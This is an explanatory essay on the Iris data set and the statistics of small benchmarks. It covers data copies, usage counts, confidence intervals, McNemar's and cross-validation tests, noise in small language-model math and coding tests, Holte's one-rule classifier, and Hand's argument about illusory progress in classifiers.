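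One reason to leave a flawed benchmark unchanged is that old and new results then refer to the same data, but a correction in a note helps only those who read it. The problem is more serious with German Credit, another UCI table. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, found many papers that use it to test whether a classifier treats men and women equally, although nobody can reliably recover a person's sex from the data. Ulrike Grömping had documented this in 2019, but researchers kept using the sex column.

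The copy in R has the correct rows. Scikit-learn, the most common machine learning library for Python, had the two wrong ones until version 0.20, released in 2018, when its developers switched to Fisher's values. Scikit-learn's documentation for *sklearn.datasets.load_iris* describes the new version as the same as R's but not UCI's. Debian's *iris.rst*, which accompanies the corrected data, still gives the mean sepal width as 3.05 cm, the mean of the uncorrected file. The mean for Fisher's flowers is 3.06 cm.

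Other copies came from UCI indirectly. Users of Weka, a free machine learning toolkit from New Zealand, could download 37 UCI problems in a single file. mldata's *datasets-UCI iris* (2010) copied the Iris table from that file and was downloaded 16,969 times. Presumably most such copies kept the two wrong rows. An R package from 1998 took its numbers from Andrews and Herzberg instead and left out setosa as too easy.

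### Is Iris the most used data set in machine learning?

People often say so, and the archive's server logs partly support the claim. Each row of the table below compares requests for the Iris file with requests for the most requested other data file in the same period.

| Period | Iris | Leading other file | Requests for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2016 | 106,997 | Adult | 338,643 |
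| April 2018 | 151,954 | Breast cancer (diagnostic) | 71,191 |
| November 2018 | 146,094 | Wi-Fi localization | 1,388,598 |
| 1–8 February 2019 | 28,238 | Adult | 43,811 |

Adult is a table of 1994 US census records, and the usual task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It was clearly ahead of Iris in UCI's log for February 2016. The Wi-Fi figure in the UCI log for November 2018 is much weaker evidence, because those requests transferred fewer than 40 bytes each on average. Most of them can't have delivered the file, and the most likely cause is a malfunctioning script. The Iris requests averaged about 4.4 kilobytes, roughly the size of the whole file.

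A download may not involve a person, since a program can fetch the same file every time it runs. The number of visits that begin at a data set's own page is probably a better measure of human interest. In April 2018, 30,564 visits began at the Iris page and 8,063 at the page for Bank Marketing, the next most popular. In a UCI log from February 2015, Iris was second with 4,310 such visits, behind a set of smartphone motion recordings with 6,396.

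The university's publicity gives a much larger number, an estimated 24 million visitors to the whole archive in 2018. That is hard to reconcile with the log for April 2018, which records about 808,000 visits, a rate of just under 10 million a year. The estimate may be based on a broader measure than visits.

These figures exclude people who load Iris from R or scikit-learn, because both come with the table and send no request to UCI. The total is therefore unknown, but it must be much higher than the archive's count.

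Iris does less well on OpenML, a site where researchers share data sets and record how methods perform on them. OpenML's *iris* entry, which dates from April 2014, has an undated count of 225 downloads by 162 people and about 7,900 runs. OpenML's *Massively Collaborative Machine Learning* (2016) lists 21,778 runs for a table of printing faults and 18,757 for one of tree growth. Automated experiments produce many of these runs, so run counts don't measure popularity very well either.

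The most used data sets in research papers are the image collections MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (over a million labelled photographs). Papers With Code, a catalogue that linked papers to the data they used, listed thousands of papers for each. ImageNet was long the most widely used of the classic visual data sets, and its use peaked in 2022, according to *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026). In research on algorithmic fairness, the most used data set is Adult. Fabris and colleagues counted 118 uses in articles from 2014 to 2021, compared with 81 for COMPAS, a table of criminal defendants, and 35 for German Credit.

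Iris may well be the data set that the most people have loaded at least once, mainly because it is used in teaching, though most research papers don't use it.

### How concentrated the field is

Heavy reuse of a few data sets goes well beyond the classic tables. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) measured it using a June 2021 download of the Papers With Code catalogue. Their main analysis covered 26,691 papers and 2,063 data sets, divided among 133 tasks such as image generation or face recognition. They counted a "usage" each time a paper used a data set, for a total of 49,008 usages.

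For each task they calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If a task has n data sets and xi is the number of usages of data set i, then

G = Σi Σj |xi − xj| / (2n Σj xj)

and multiplying by n/(n − 1) corrects a bias in small samples. The result is 0 when papers use all the data sets equally and 1 when they all use the same one. For example, suppose researchers on some task use one data set 17 times and four others twice each. The sum of the differences is 120 and the denominator is 250, which gives 0.48, or 0.60 after the correction.

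That was the median for a task in 2020. For comparison, the paper gives income coefficients of about 0.41 for the United States and 0.63 for South Africa. Koch and colleagues also estimated that concentration rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, after allowing for the size and age of each task. The trend was weaker in language research, where its direction depended on the details of the statistical model.

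Researchers also often borrow data sets made for other tasks. In more than half of the tasks, borrowed data sets accounted for at least 57.8% of usages. In image generation, an extreme case, only about 7% of papers tested on data designed for that task. For most tasks, researchers had created more data sets than they had borrowed, but other researchers mostly ignored the new ones.

In a separate analysis, Koch and colleagues traced each data set to the institution of the last author on the paper that introduced it. Data sets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of 43,140 usages. They warn that a few wealthy universities and companies could end up setting the research agenda for everyone, though they say that showing this was beyond the scope of their paper.

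The figures depend on a catalogue built by volunteers and keyword searches, and the researchers had to discard many doubtful matches. The main trend held up when they tested several alternative choices. A more important limit for the history of Iris is that the catalogue has few papers from before 2015, so it can't show whether the field was more or less concentrated in the 1990s, when the UCI tables were the usual test.

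Later counts in narrower fields are mixed. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) examined models trained on satellite and map data, and found a Gini coefficient of 0.51 that had stopped rising after 2023. In that field, the complaint is that researchers share too few benchmarks. Of 143 papers, 50 used none of the ten most popular benchmarks, and the number of benchmarks that appeared in only one paper grew from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. With so little overlap, nobody can say which model is best. Comparing results requires some concentration, and Koch and colleagues themselves call a degree of it "necessary and healthy".

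### Why a data set lasts

Iris became a standard test file in large part because it is convenient. In R a user types "iris", and in Python one call to scikit-learn's load_iris returns the measurements and the species, already separated. The scikit-learn page for that function links to 39 examples and release notes that use it, on subjects from decision trees to clustering. A student who works through the manual sees the data set repeatedly and is likely to use it when trying out something new.

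Teachers have other reasons for using the data. Cook's talk quotes a list by the statistician Nick Cox that starts with "Small but not trivial" and includes Fisher's reputation, tradition, inertia and the availability of flower pictures. Cook adds that the data are pretty, clean and "as close to simulated data as you can get". This mostly helps in a first lesson, because a student can plot all 150 flowers and see why a method misclassifies one.

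Building a large data set takes money, and sometimes access to medical records or recordings from self-driving cars, so most researchers have to reuse what a few institutions provide. A new iris table would be cheap to make, since Anderson could pick a hundred flowers in a day. An advantage of Iris is that experiments on it need little computation. Most methods finish in well under a second, and the table is small enough even for experimental quantum hardware.

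Researchers also choose a data set with reviewers in mind. Koch and colleagues argue that a good score on a well-known benchmark brings credibility, even when a less familiar benchmark would suit the problem better. Each paper that uses a data set also makes it more familiar to the next reviewer, which encourages further use. Official recognition doesn't reliably make a data set popular. In *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026), a survey of research on educational data, two winners of a prize for data sets each appeared six times and a third only once.

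Aha started the archive so that researchers could compare their results with earlier papers, and this is still the best scientific argument for reusing an old table. The argument is weakened for Iris because older papers often leave unclear which copy the researchers used or how they scored their methods. OpenML addresses this by fixing the procedure in advance, as a "task" that everyone runs in the same way. Its Iris entry has 58 tasks, and the most popular, ten-fold cross-validation scored by accuracy, has 4,443 runs. Other tasks hold out a third of the flowers or repeat the cross-validation ten times.

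## How small a difference in accuracy 150 cases can detect

Two researchers' scores can be compared if they use the same copy of the table and the same cross-validation procedure. Each of the 150 flowers counts for 0.67 percentage points, so a method that classifies 147 correctly scores two points higher than one that classifies 144 correctly. Whether that difference is meaningful depends on how much the scores would have changed if Anderson had picked other flowers from the same colonies.

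### The margin of error on one score

Suppose a classifier is right on a fraction p of all the flowers from some source, and a researcher tests it on n of them, picked at random. Each flower is then like the toss of a biased coin, and the probability of getting exactly k right is

P(k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

This is the binomial distribution. To find its spread, count a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The average result for one flower is p, and the variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent results add up, so the number correct has variance np(1 − p), and the fraction correct has a standard deviation of

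√(p(1 − p) / n)

If a classifier's true accuracy is 96%, the standard error of its measured accuracy on 150 flowers is 1.6 percentage points, or 2.4 flowers. Such a classifier will get 147 or more right about one time in seven.

In practice the researcher knows the score, q, and wants to know p. The usual shortcut is to put q into the formula in place of p and go 1.96 standard deviations each way. For 147 out of 150 this gives 95.8% to 100.2%, and no classifier is right more than 100% of the time. Edwin Wilson proposed a better interval in 1927. It contains every p for which the observed score would be within 1.96 standard deviations, with the standard deviation calculated from p itself:

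(q − p)² ≤ z² p(1 − p) / n, where z = 1.96

This is a quadratic in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

[q + z²/2n ± z √(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

| Correct | Score | 95% interval, shortcut | 95% interval, Wilson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 147 of 150 | 98.0% | 95.8% to 100.2% | 94.3% to 99.3% |
| 144 of 150 | 96.0% | 92.9% to 99.1% | 91.5% to 98.2% |
| 29 of 30 | 96.7% | 90.2% to 103.1% | 83.3% to 99.4% |
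| 30 of 30 | 100% | 100% to 100% | 88.6% to 100% |

The last two rows are for a test set of 30 flowers, those left after training on 80% of the 150. Each flower then accounts for 3.3 percentage points of accuracy, and a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of 89%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how inaccurate the shortcut is on small tests of language models. They simulated 80,000 tests with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, setting each model's true accuracy themselves, and counted how often each kind of interval contained it. With 100 questions, the shortcut's 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Wilson's interval came close to its stated level even on the smaller tests, as did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. For 147 correct out of 150, these two intervals are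 almost the same.

Their 92.5% is an average over accuracies from 0 to 100%, and the shortcut is much worse near the top, where most Iris scores are. If a classifier's true accuracy is 98%, the shortcut's interval from 150 flowers contains 98% only about 80% of the time, compared with 97% for Wilson's. The shortcut fails mainly when the classifier makes no errors or just one, because the interval is then far too narrow.

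### Counting only the disagreements

The Wilson intervals for 147 and 144 correct overlap heavily, but we can't judge from this whether one method is better, because both classified the same flowers. Flowers that both methods get right, or both get wrong, are no evidence about which is better, so McNemar's test uses only the flowers that exactly one method gets right. If the methods are equally accurate, each of these disagreements is equally likely to favour either one, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact version of the test gives the probability that the same number of fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as the disagreements did, in either direction.

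Pairing can greatly change the result of a significance test. In Mardia's comparison on sepal measurements alone, the kernel classifier got 127 flowers right and Fisher's discriminant got 117. If these scores came from separate samples, the difference would be 6.7 points with a standard error of 4.5, which is not significant (p = 0.14). But Mardia reports that the two rules assigned the same species to 132 flowers, so there are at most 18 that only one rule got right. With a lead of ten, the kernel classifier must have won those by 14 to 4 or a more lopsided split, so p is at most 0.031. The maximum likelihood rule got 120 right, seven fewer than the kernel classifier, and the two assigned different species to 11 flowers. For that comparison, p is between 0.016 and 0.065, depending on how many of the 11 both rules got wrong. All of these are resubstitution counts, and no significance test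 can correct for that.

If all m disagreements favour the same method, then p = 2 × (½)ᵐ. Five disagreements give 0.0625 and six give 0.031, so it takes at least six to get below the usual limit of 0.05. When some disagreements favour the other method, the lead has to be larger.

| Disagreements | Least lopsided significant split | Lead, in flowers | Lead, in points (n = 150) | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
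| 5 | none | – | – | – |
| 6 | 6–0 | 6 | 4.0 | 0.031 |
| 9 | 8–1 | 7 | 4.7 | 0.039 |
| 12 | 10–2 | 8 | 5.3 | 0.039 |
| 15 | 12–3 | 9 | 6.0 | 0.035 |
| 20 | 15–5 | 10 | 6.7 | 0.041 |

Software often uses an approximation. Stata's *approximate statistical tests for comparing binary classifier error rates using h2oml* (2025) gives it, for large samples, as the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum. A value above 3.84 is significant. With only four disagreements, all one way, the formula gives 16/4 = 4, which exceeds that threshold even though the exact p is 0.125. Dietterich's *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (1998) subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring. With this correction, six disagreements, all one way, are again needed for significance, since a 5–0 split gives 3.2 and a 6–0 split gives 4.2.

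### The ceiling on Iris

One classifier can outperform another only on flowers that the other misclassifies. If a classifier makes five or fewer errors on the 150 flowers (an accuracy of at least 96.7%), no other classifier can be significantly more accurate, even one that makes no errors.

Fisher's method already makes too few errors for even a perfect rival to be significantly better on these 150 flowers. In ten-part cross-validation, the linear discriminant on all four measurements misclassifies three flowers. A perfect rival would disagree with it only on those three, giving a p of 0.25. *Normal-Theory Discriminant Analysis of Iris Data*, a worked example in the manual for the statistics package SAS, reports a cross-validated error rate of 0.0267, or four flowers. The rule there is almost certainly the quadratic version of the discriminant, which allows each species its own covariance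 matrix. A perfect rival would disagree with it on four flowers, giving a p of 0.125. A one-sided test chosen in advance would require five disagreements instead of six, which is still more than the number of errors either rule makes.

So nobody can use the Iris data to show that a new method is better than one from the 1930s. In 2016, Shinmura compared eight linear discriminants on several data sets and found little difference between them on Iris. Mardia quotes Shinmura's similar conclusion: "we should no longer use iris data as the evaluation data".

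A ​test on 150 cases can show that one method is worse than another, but the result can depend on a single flower. Mardia's ratio rule makes eight errors and the genetic discriminant makes two. The ratio rule also misclassifies those two flowers, because both are versicolor with the sepal-to-petal proportion of a virginica. The genetic discriminant classifies the ratio rule's other six errors correctly, which gives a 6–0 split and a p of 0.031. The maximum likelihood rule makes the same two errors as the genetic discriminant and one more, on flower 134, which the ratio rule classifies correctly. When the ratio rule is compared with the maximum likelihood rule, the split is therefore 6–1 and p rises to 0.125.

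Even a large real difference can go undetected. Suppose one method is perfect and another has a true accuracy of 96%. The weaker one will make six or more errors on 150 flowers, enough for a significant result, only 56% of the time, so a researcher would miss the difference 44% of the time. Smaller differences need far more data. If two classifiers have true accuracies of 98% and 99% and disagree on 3% of cases, a researcher needs about 2,350 cases for an 80% chance of a significant result.

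### Why cross-validation doesn't help much

Ten-part cross-validation tests the model on all 150 flowers and produces ten separate scores. A margin of error calculated from the spread of those scores is usually too small, because the calculation treats them as independent experiments when they are not.

The ten scores aren't independent because the training sets overlap. Each contains 135 flowers, and any two share 120. If those 120 are misleading, both classifiers will be less accurate. Dietterich checked this on a letter recognition task, using two algorithms with equal error rates. The differences between the algorithms on two folds of the same cross-validation were significantly correlated. When he took the folds from independent data sets, he found no significant correlation.

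Dietterich then simulated pairs of algorithms that had the same overall error rate but made their errors on different halves of the cases. One algorithm will seem to be ahead on any test set that doesn't contain the two halves in equal numbers, and a good statistical test shouldn't report this as a real difference. He counted how often each of five tests wrongly found a difference. The worst was a t test on the scores from repeated random splits into training and test sets, which was the most popular method at the time. The t test on ten-fold cross-validation was better but still gave somewhat too many false alarms. McNemar's test gave few, although it doesn't account for how the result would change with a different training set.

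For algorithms fast enough to run ten times, Dietterich recommended a new test. The researcher splits the data into halves, trains both algorithms on each half and tests them on the other, and does this five times, with a new split each time. The two training sets in each split have no cases in common. The test statistic is the first of the ten differences in error rate divided by a standard deviation estimated from all ten. Alpaydin (1999), in *Combined 5 X 2 Cv F Test*, noticed that the outcome could depend on which difference came first, and proposed a version that combines all ten. On Iris, either test would train on 75 flowers, so the result would apply to methods trained on half the data set.

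Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula can estimate the variance of a cross-validated score without bias for every possible distribution of the data. This is because part of the error is common to all the folds and moves their scores up or down together. From a single data set, nobody can tell such a shift from a higher or lower true accuracy. The theorem doesn't rule out estimates that are good enough in practice, or that are unbiased under extra assumptions.

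In *Cross-validation failure* (2017), Varoquaux generated artificial data with two classes, trained a linear classifier that was right about 75% of the time, and compared its cross-validated accuracy with its accuracy on 10,000 new cases. He combined these simulations with results from brain imaging studies to give rough margins of error that the cross-validated score should fall within nine times out of ten.

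| Cases | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Margin of error | ±15 points | ±10 points | ±6 points | ±3 points |

Binomial sampling error alone would give a margin of ±7 points for 100 cases, so other sources of variation, such as the choice of training data, add a good deal. In his simulations, margins calculated from the spread across folds were at most 70% as wide as they should have been. *Validating the Validation* (2019), a reanalysis of methods for predicting the biological activity of molecules, adapted the simulations to a different measure of performance and also found that such margins were often too narrow.

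Varoquaux's error margins are too wide for Iris, because scores vary less when accuracy is close to 100%, but they fit harder problems much better. In his survey of 642 brain imaging studies, the typical study had 89 cases, and studies with few cases tended to report higher accuracies than studies with many. He suspects this is because researchers try several analyses and publish the one with the best result, though he acknowledges that larger groups of patients may also be more varied and so harder to classify.

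Old results are even harder to interpret because they often come without a margin of error. *Statlog Datasets*, an online collection of published benchmark results, warns that many of its entries are single numbers, and that the results of most classifiers can change by several per cent when the data are split slightly differently.

### Pooling many small data sets

A researcher who wants a method that works well in general can still test it on many small data sets and see whether it is consistently more accurate than other methods, even if no single difference is significant.

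*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) recommends the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test for comparing two methods across several data sets. The researcher takes the difference in score on each data set, ranks the differences by absolute size, and adds up the ranks separately for each method's wins. If the methods are equally good, the two sums should be similar.

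Demšar's example compares two versions of C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, on 14 tables from the UCI repository. One version used a fixed setting for the smallest group of cases a tree may separate, and the other tuned that setting to each table. Tuning gave a higher score on ten tables, a lower score on two and the same score on two. The rank sums were 93 and 12, and the difference was significant because the smaller sum was no more than 21. On Iris, tuning lowered the score by 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a test on Iris alone would have shown a tiny difference in the wrong direction.

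Pooling also avoids the problem of overlapping training sets. The test needs only one reliable score per data set, and it estimates variation from the differences between data sets, which are independent of each other. Varoquaux likewise believes that testing on several data sets is the only sound way to develop methods when samples are as small as those in brain imaging. He admits that he hadn't always done this and that some of his promising results had not generalized.

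In this approach, however, the sample size is the number of data sets. As with coin tosses, a method that wins on all of five data sets has a p of 0.0625, so at least six are needed to reach the 0.05 level. Demšar notes that studies may use as few as five. Data sets on which every method does well add little, because the differences are small and get low ranks. In the example, Iris contributed 3.5 of the 105 rank points. Dietterich had objected in 1998 that such tests ignore how uncertain each comparison is. Demšar's answer is that the scores on each data set must already be reliable, which is hard to achieve with only 150 rows.

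A significant result over 14 UCI tables also supports a conclusion only about similar problems, because the tables are not a random sample of the problems people need to solve.

### Language model tests of the same size

Some of the best-known tests of language models are about as small as Iris. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, has two 15-problem papers each year, and developers usually report a score on all 30 problems. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult science questions. The table below applies the same calculations to Iris and these three tests.

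| Test | Cases | One case is worth | 95% interval for a score of about 90% | Smallest significant lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME, one year | 30 | 3.3 points | 74.4% to 96.5% | 20.0 points |
| Iris | 150 | 0.7 points | 84.2% to 93.8% | 4.0 points |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.6 points | 84.7% to 93.9% | 3.7 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.5 points | 84.9% to 93.4% | 3.0 points |

The last column assumes that each model answers every question once. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one run and fail on the next. Repeating the test many times averages out this randomness and can reveal quite small differences on those particular problems, but 30 problems are still a small sample of mathematics.

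In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small open models 20 times each on three mathematics tests, changing only the random seed, which determines the model's random choices. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. A standard deviation of 15 can't be right for AIME, because independent attempts at its 30 problems give at most 9.1 points, so that figure is probably the gap between high-scoring and low-scoring runs. In their main results, most of the standard deviations on the 2024 AIME are between 3 and 7 points, or one to two problems.

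The same model's AIME score also differed by up to 8 points between computer clusters, even after averaging over several runs. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are, moved scores by up to 15 points. One model scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small, but several of the published results they looked at came from a single run.

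They then retested models that other groups had published, using the same hardware and software and ten runs on AIME. Many of these models started from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which their developers had trained further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
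| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The figures after the ± are standard deviations between runs. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on AIME and two other tests. In the retest, their three models gained 0.2, 2.6 and 1.0 points on the 2024 AIME, none of them significant. DeepScaleR's improvement was real, at about 8 points on both years' tests. That is only two and a half problems, but over ten runs it is more than three standard errors.

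Hochlehnert and colleagues have weaker evidence for their claim about FastCuRL. They say that its gain didn't carry over significantly to the 2025 problems, and take this as a sign that its training had fitted the older test too closely. The gain shrank from 7.6 points to 4.7, but the smaller gain is still 2.3 standard errors from zero. The shrinkage is about one standard error, so noise is enough to explain it.

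A small test can detect a large effect. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on worked solutions from stronger models raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 12.3% to 53.0% in the best case. That is a gain of about 12 problems out of 30, which is more than any reasonable estimate of the noise could explain.

By late 2026 the strongest language models had largely solved tests at this level, so their scores, like the linear discriminant's on Iris, leave little room for a measurable improvement. If a model gets 25 of 30 right on AIME, 159 of 164 on HumanEval or 193 of 198 on GPQA Diamond, even a perfect score by another model on a single run would not be significantly better.

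Harder tests won't necessarily be larger, because expert questions are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students labelled and lawyers checked, which cost an estimated $2 million. FrontierMath has around 300 very difficult mathematics problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

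## How close simple rules come to the best methods

Fisher's discriminant makes three errors on the Iris data in cross-validation, too few for any newer method to be measurably better. A much cruder rule that uses only petal width makes about twice as many. The gap between the accuracy of a simple baseline and the best attainable accuracy is the data set's headroom, and Iris has very little. Since the early 1990s, researchers have argued about whether other classic data sets, and real problems, also have little headroom.

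### A classifier that uses one measurement

Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, described a program called 1R, which works in three steps:

1. For each measurement, sort the training cases by value and cut the range into intervals.
2. Give each interval the class that is commonest in it.
3. Count the training errors of each measurement's rule, and keep the measurement with the fewest.

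With enough cuts, every interval would contain only one class, and the rule would memorise the training cases. To prevent this, 1R normally requires every interval except the last to contain more than six cases of its most common class. It then extends the interval until the next value has a different most common class.

The table below counts the Iris flowers by petal width.

| Petal width (cm) | Setosa | Versicolor | Virginica |
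| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 to 0.6 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 to 1.3 | 0 | 28 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 1.6 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.8 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| 1.9 to 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 34 |

Starting with the narrowest petals, 1R ends its first interval at 0.6 cm because all the flowers at the next value, 1.0 cm, are versicolor. The second interval continues through 1.7 cm, where versicolor and virginica tie, because a tie doesn't end an interval. The last interval starts at 1.8 cm, where virginica outnumbers versicolor 11 to 1. The rule labels these intervals setosa, versicolor and virginica, in that order. It misclassifies one versicolor and five virginica, which gives the resubstitution accuracy of 96.0% that Holte reports.

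The same procedure on petal length makes seven errors, so petal width wins by one flower. The sepal measurements do far worse.

Fisher's genetic discriminant, which uses all four measurements, misclassifies two of the flowers it was fitted to. One is flower 71, the versicolor that the petal-width rule also misclassifies. The two rules classify six flowers differently, and the discriminant is right on five of them. McNemar's test gives a p of 0.22 for that split, so this comparison doesn't establish that four measurements are better than one.

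### Holte's sixteen data sets

Holte compared 1R with C4, an early version of the decision-tree program C4.5, on 16 data sets. Fourteen came from the UCI repository and two were variants of those. On each data set, he trained both programs on a random two thirds of the cases, tested them on the remaining third, and averaged the results over 25 splits. The table below shows seven of the results, along with the accuracy of always guessing the most common class.

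| Data set | Commonest class | 1R | C4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iris | 33.3% | 93.5% | 93.8% |
| Congressional votes | 61.4% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| Mushrooms | 51.8% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| Breast cancer (Ljubljana) | 70.3% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Glass | 35.5% | 53.8% | 63.2% |
| Soybean diseases | 36.2% | 81.0% | 97.5% |
| Chess endgames | 52.2% | 67.6% | 99.2% |

On Iris, 1R was 0.3 percentage points less accurate than C4, a difference of about a seventh of a flower in a test set of 50. Over all 16 data sets, 1R averaged 5.7 points less than C4, but the chess and soybean data sets account for much of that gap. Without them, the average gap was 3.1 points.

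The chess table is hard for 1R because 35 of its 36 columns have only two possible values. A rule based on one such column can only divide the positions into two groups, while C4 could apply up to 13 tests in a row. The soybean table has a similar limitation. The columns of the voting table also have few values, but a single vote was enough to identify the party of 95% of the members of Congress.

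A small gap between 1R and C4 can also mean that neither works. On the breast cancer data, 1R did worse than always guessing the most common class, and C4 beat that guess by less than two percentage points. Holte notes that few programs had done much better on this data set. On Iris, by contrast, using one petal measurement raises accuracy from 33% to over 90%.

He also collected published results for the same data sets. Of 50 results for other methods on Iris, 27 were below 1R's 93.5%. The highest was 98.0%, for Fisher's linear discriminant, ahead of methods developed over the following decades. He warns that the researchers used different procedures and perhaps different versions of the data, so small differences in this list mean nothing.

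Holte concluded that researchers should compare new methods with 1R instead of with always predicting the most common class. For convenience, he suggested using 1R's resubstitution accuracy. On Iris, this raises the baseline from 33.3% to 96.0%. This accuracy was also a good predictor of how well other methods did. Excluding the chess data set, its correlation with the median published accuracy was 0.99.

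### Are real problems this easy?

Holte addressed the objection that these data sets were unusually easy by asking whether they represented real problems. He counted a data set as representative if it came from a real field and nobody had reworked its columns to help a learning program. He judged that nine of the 16 met this standard, or very likely did. The two that probably failed it were chess and soybeans, where 1R did worst. A chess expert had designed the endgame columns so that a decision-tree program could learn from them.

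He wrote that there was no published information on how the other five data sets, including Iris, came about. This is wrong for Iris, because Anderson described his fieldwork in 1935. Anderson collected the measurements for botany, so Iris passes the test. But he knew irises well and had already picked out useful measurements, which is a large part of why a simple rule works.

Holte argued that problems with simple solutions are common enough that researchers should try simple rules first, and accept a more complex rule only if it is more accurate. He acknowledged that some real problems are hard, such as predicting a protein's structure from its amino acids or judging a chess position from a plain description of the board.

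### Hand's "illusion of progress"

Hand, a statistician with long experience of bank lending, went further in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006). He argued that much of the apparent progress since Fisher's discriminant would disappear in practical use.

He measured how much of the attainable improvement the linear discriminant already captures. Let m₀ be the error rate of always guessing the commonest class, m_L the error rate of the linear discriminant and m_T the lowest error rate he could find in the literature. The proportion captured is

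(m₀ − m_L) / (m₀ − m_T)

He calculated this for ten randomly chosen data sets. The table shows seven of them. The last column, which is not in his table, gives the discriminant's error rate divided by the best error rate.

| Data set | Commonest class | Linear discriminant | Best method | Proportion captured | Ratio of errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image segmentation | 76.0% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 0.91 | 5.9 |
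| Satellite images | 75.8% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 0.89 | 1.9 |
| DNA splice sites | 47.5% | 5.7% | 3.3% | 0.95 | 1.7 |
| Congressional votes | 38.6% | 4.6% | 2.7% | 0.95 | 1.7 |
| Vehicle outlines | 75.0% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| Breast cancer (Wisconsin) | 34.5% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 0.96 | 1.5 |
| Pima diabetes | 35.0% | 22.1% | 19.8% | 0.85 | 1.1 |

On two of the other three, the discriminant was as good as any method he found. The tenth, an artificial problem called Waveform, has a listed best error rate of 0.35%, which is almost certainly a mistake, because noise in the data gives even an ideal rule an error rate of about 14%.

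Iris wasn't in the sample, but Holte's survey includes results for it. None of those published results was better than the linear discriminant's, so by this measure the linear discriminant achieves all of the attainable improvement on Iris. 1R achieves 93% of it using a single measurement.

Hand used a simple model to explain why the first step usually gains the most. Suppose we predict some quantity from d measurements, each of which has correlation τ with the quantity and ρ with every other measurement. The share of the variance they explain simplifies to

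dτ² / (1 + (d − 1)ρ)

If both correlations are 0.5, the first measurement explains 25% of the variance. The second adds about 8 percentage points, the third about 4 and the fourth 2.5, because each new measurement mostly repeats information in the earlier ones.

He also argues that real applications are too unstable for the remaining gains to matter. His main example was a set of 92,258 personal loans from a British bank. He trained a linear discriminant and a decision tree on 2,500 of the first 5,000 customers, then applied them to later ones. The tree did better at first, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. The loans ran for two years, so the bank would have been dealing with roughly its 40,000th customer when it learned which of its first customers were good risks. The tree's lead would therefore have been fading by the time the bank could use the tree.

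Wrong labels can distort the estimated odds. Suppose 5% of good customers are labelled "bad" and 5% of bad customers are labelled "good". By Hand's formula, an applicant whose true odds of being good are 20 to 1 will seem to have odds of 9.8 to 1. A bank that lends only at odds above 10 to 1 would turn this applicant away. The definition of "bad" can also be arbitrary. A bank might count customers as defaulting after three missed months and later decide that four would be more useful. A method that fits the old definition very precisely gains little from that precision under the new one.

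The loan example is good evidence that drift can erase a small advantage, but it covers only one bank and two methods. The points about labels show what could go wrong, but not how often it does.

### The replies

*Statistical Science* published the article with several replies. In the most critical, *Comment* (2006), the statistician Jerome Friedman agreed that early gains are larger than later ones, that inventors' comparisons of their own methods are suspect, and that drift is a serious problem. He didn't agree that these points make progress an illusion.

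Friedman read the table of ten data sets differently. On six of them, the linear discriminant made at least 45% more errors than the best method, and on image segmentation it made nearly six times as many. He pointed out that if a program that reads zip codes makes twice as many errors, the post office pays twice as much to deal with misdirected mail. He knew of no problem in which costs were proportional to Hand's measure.

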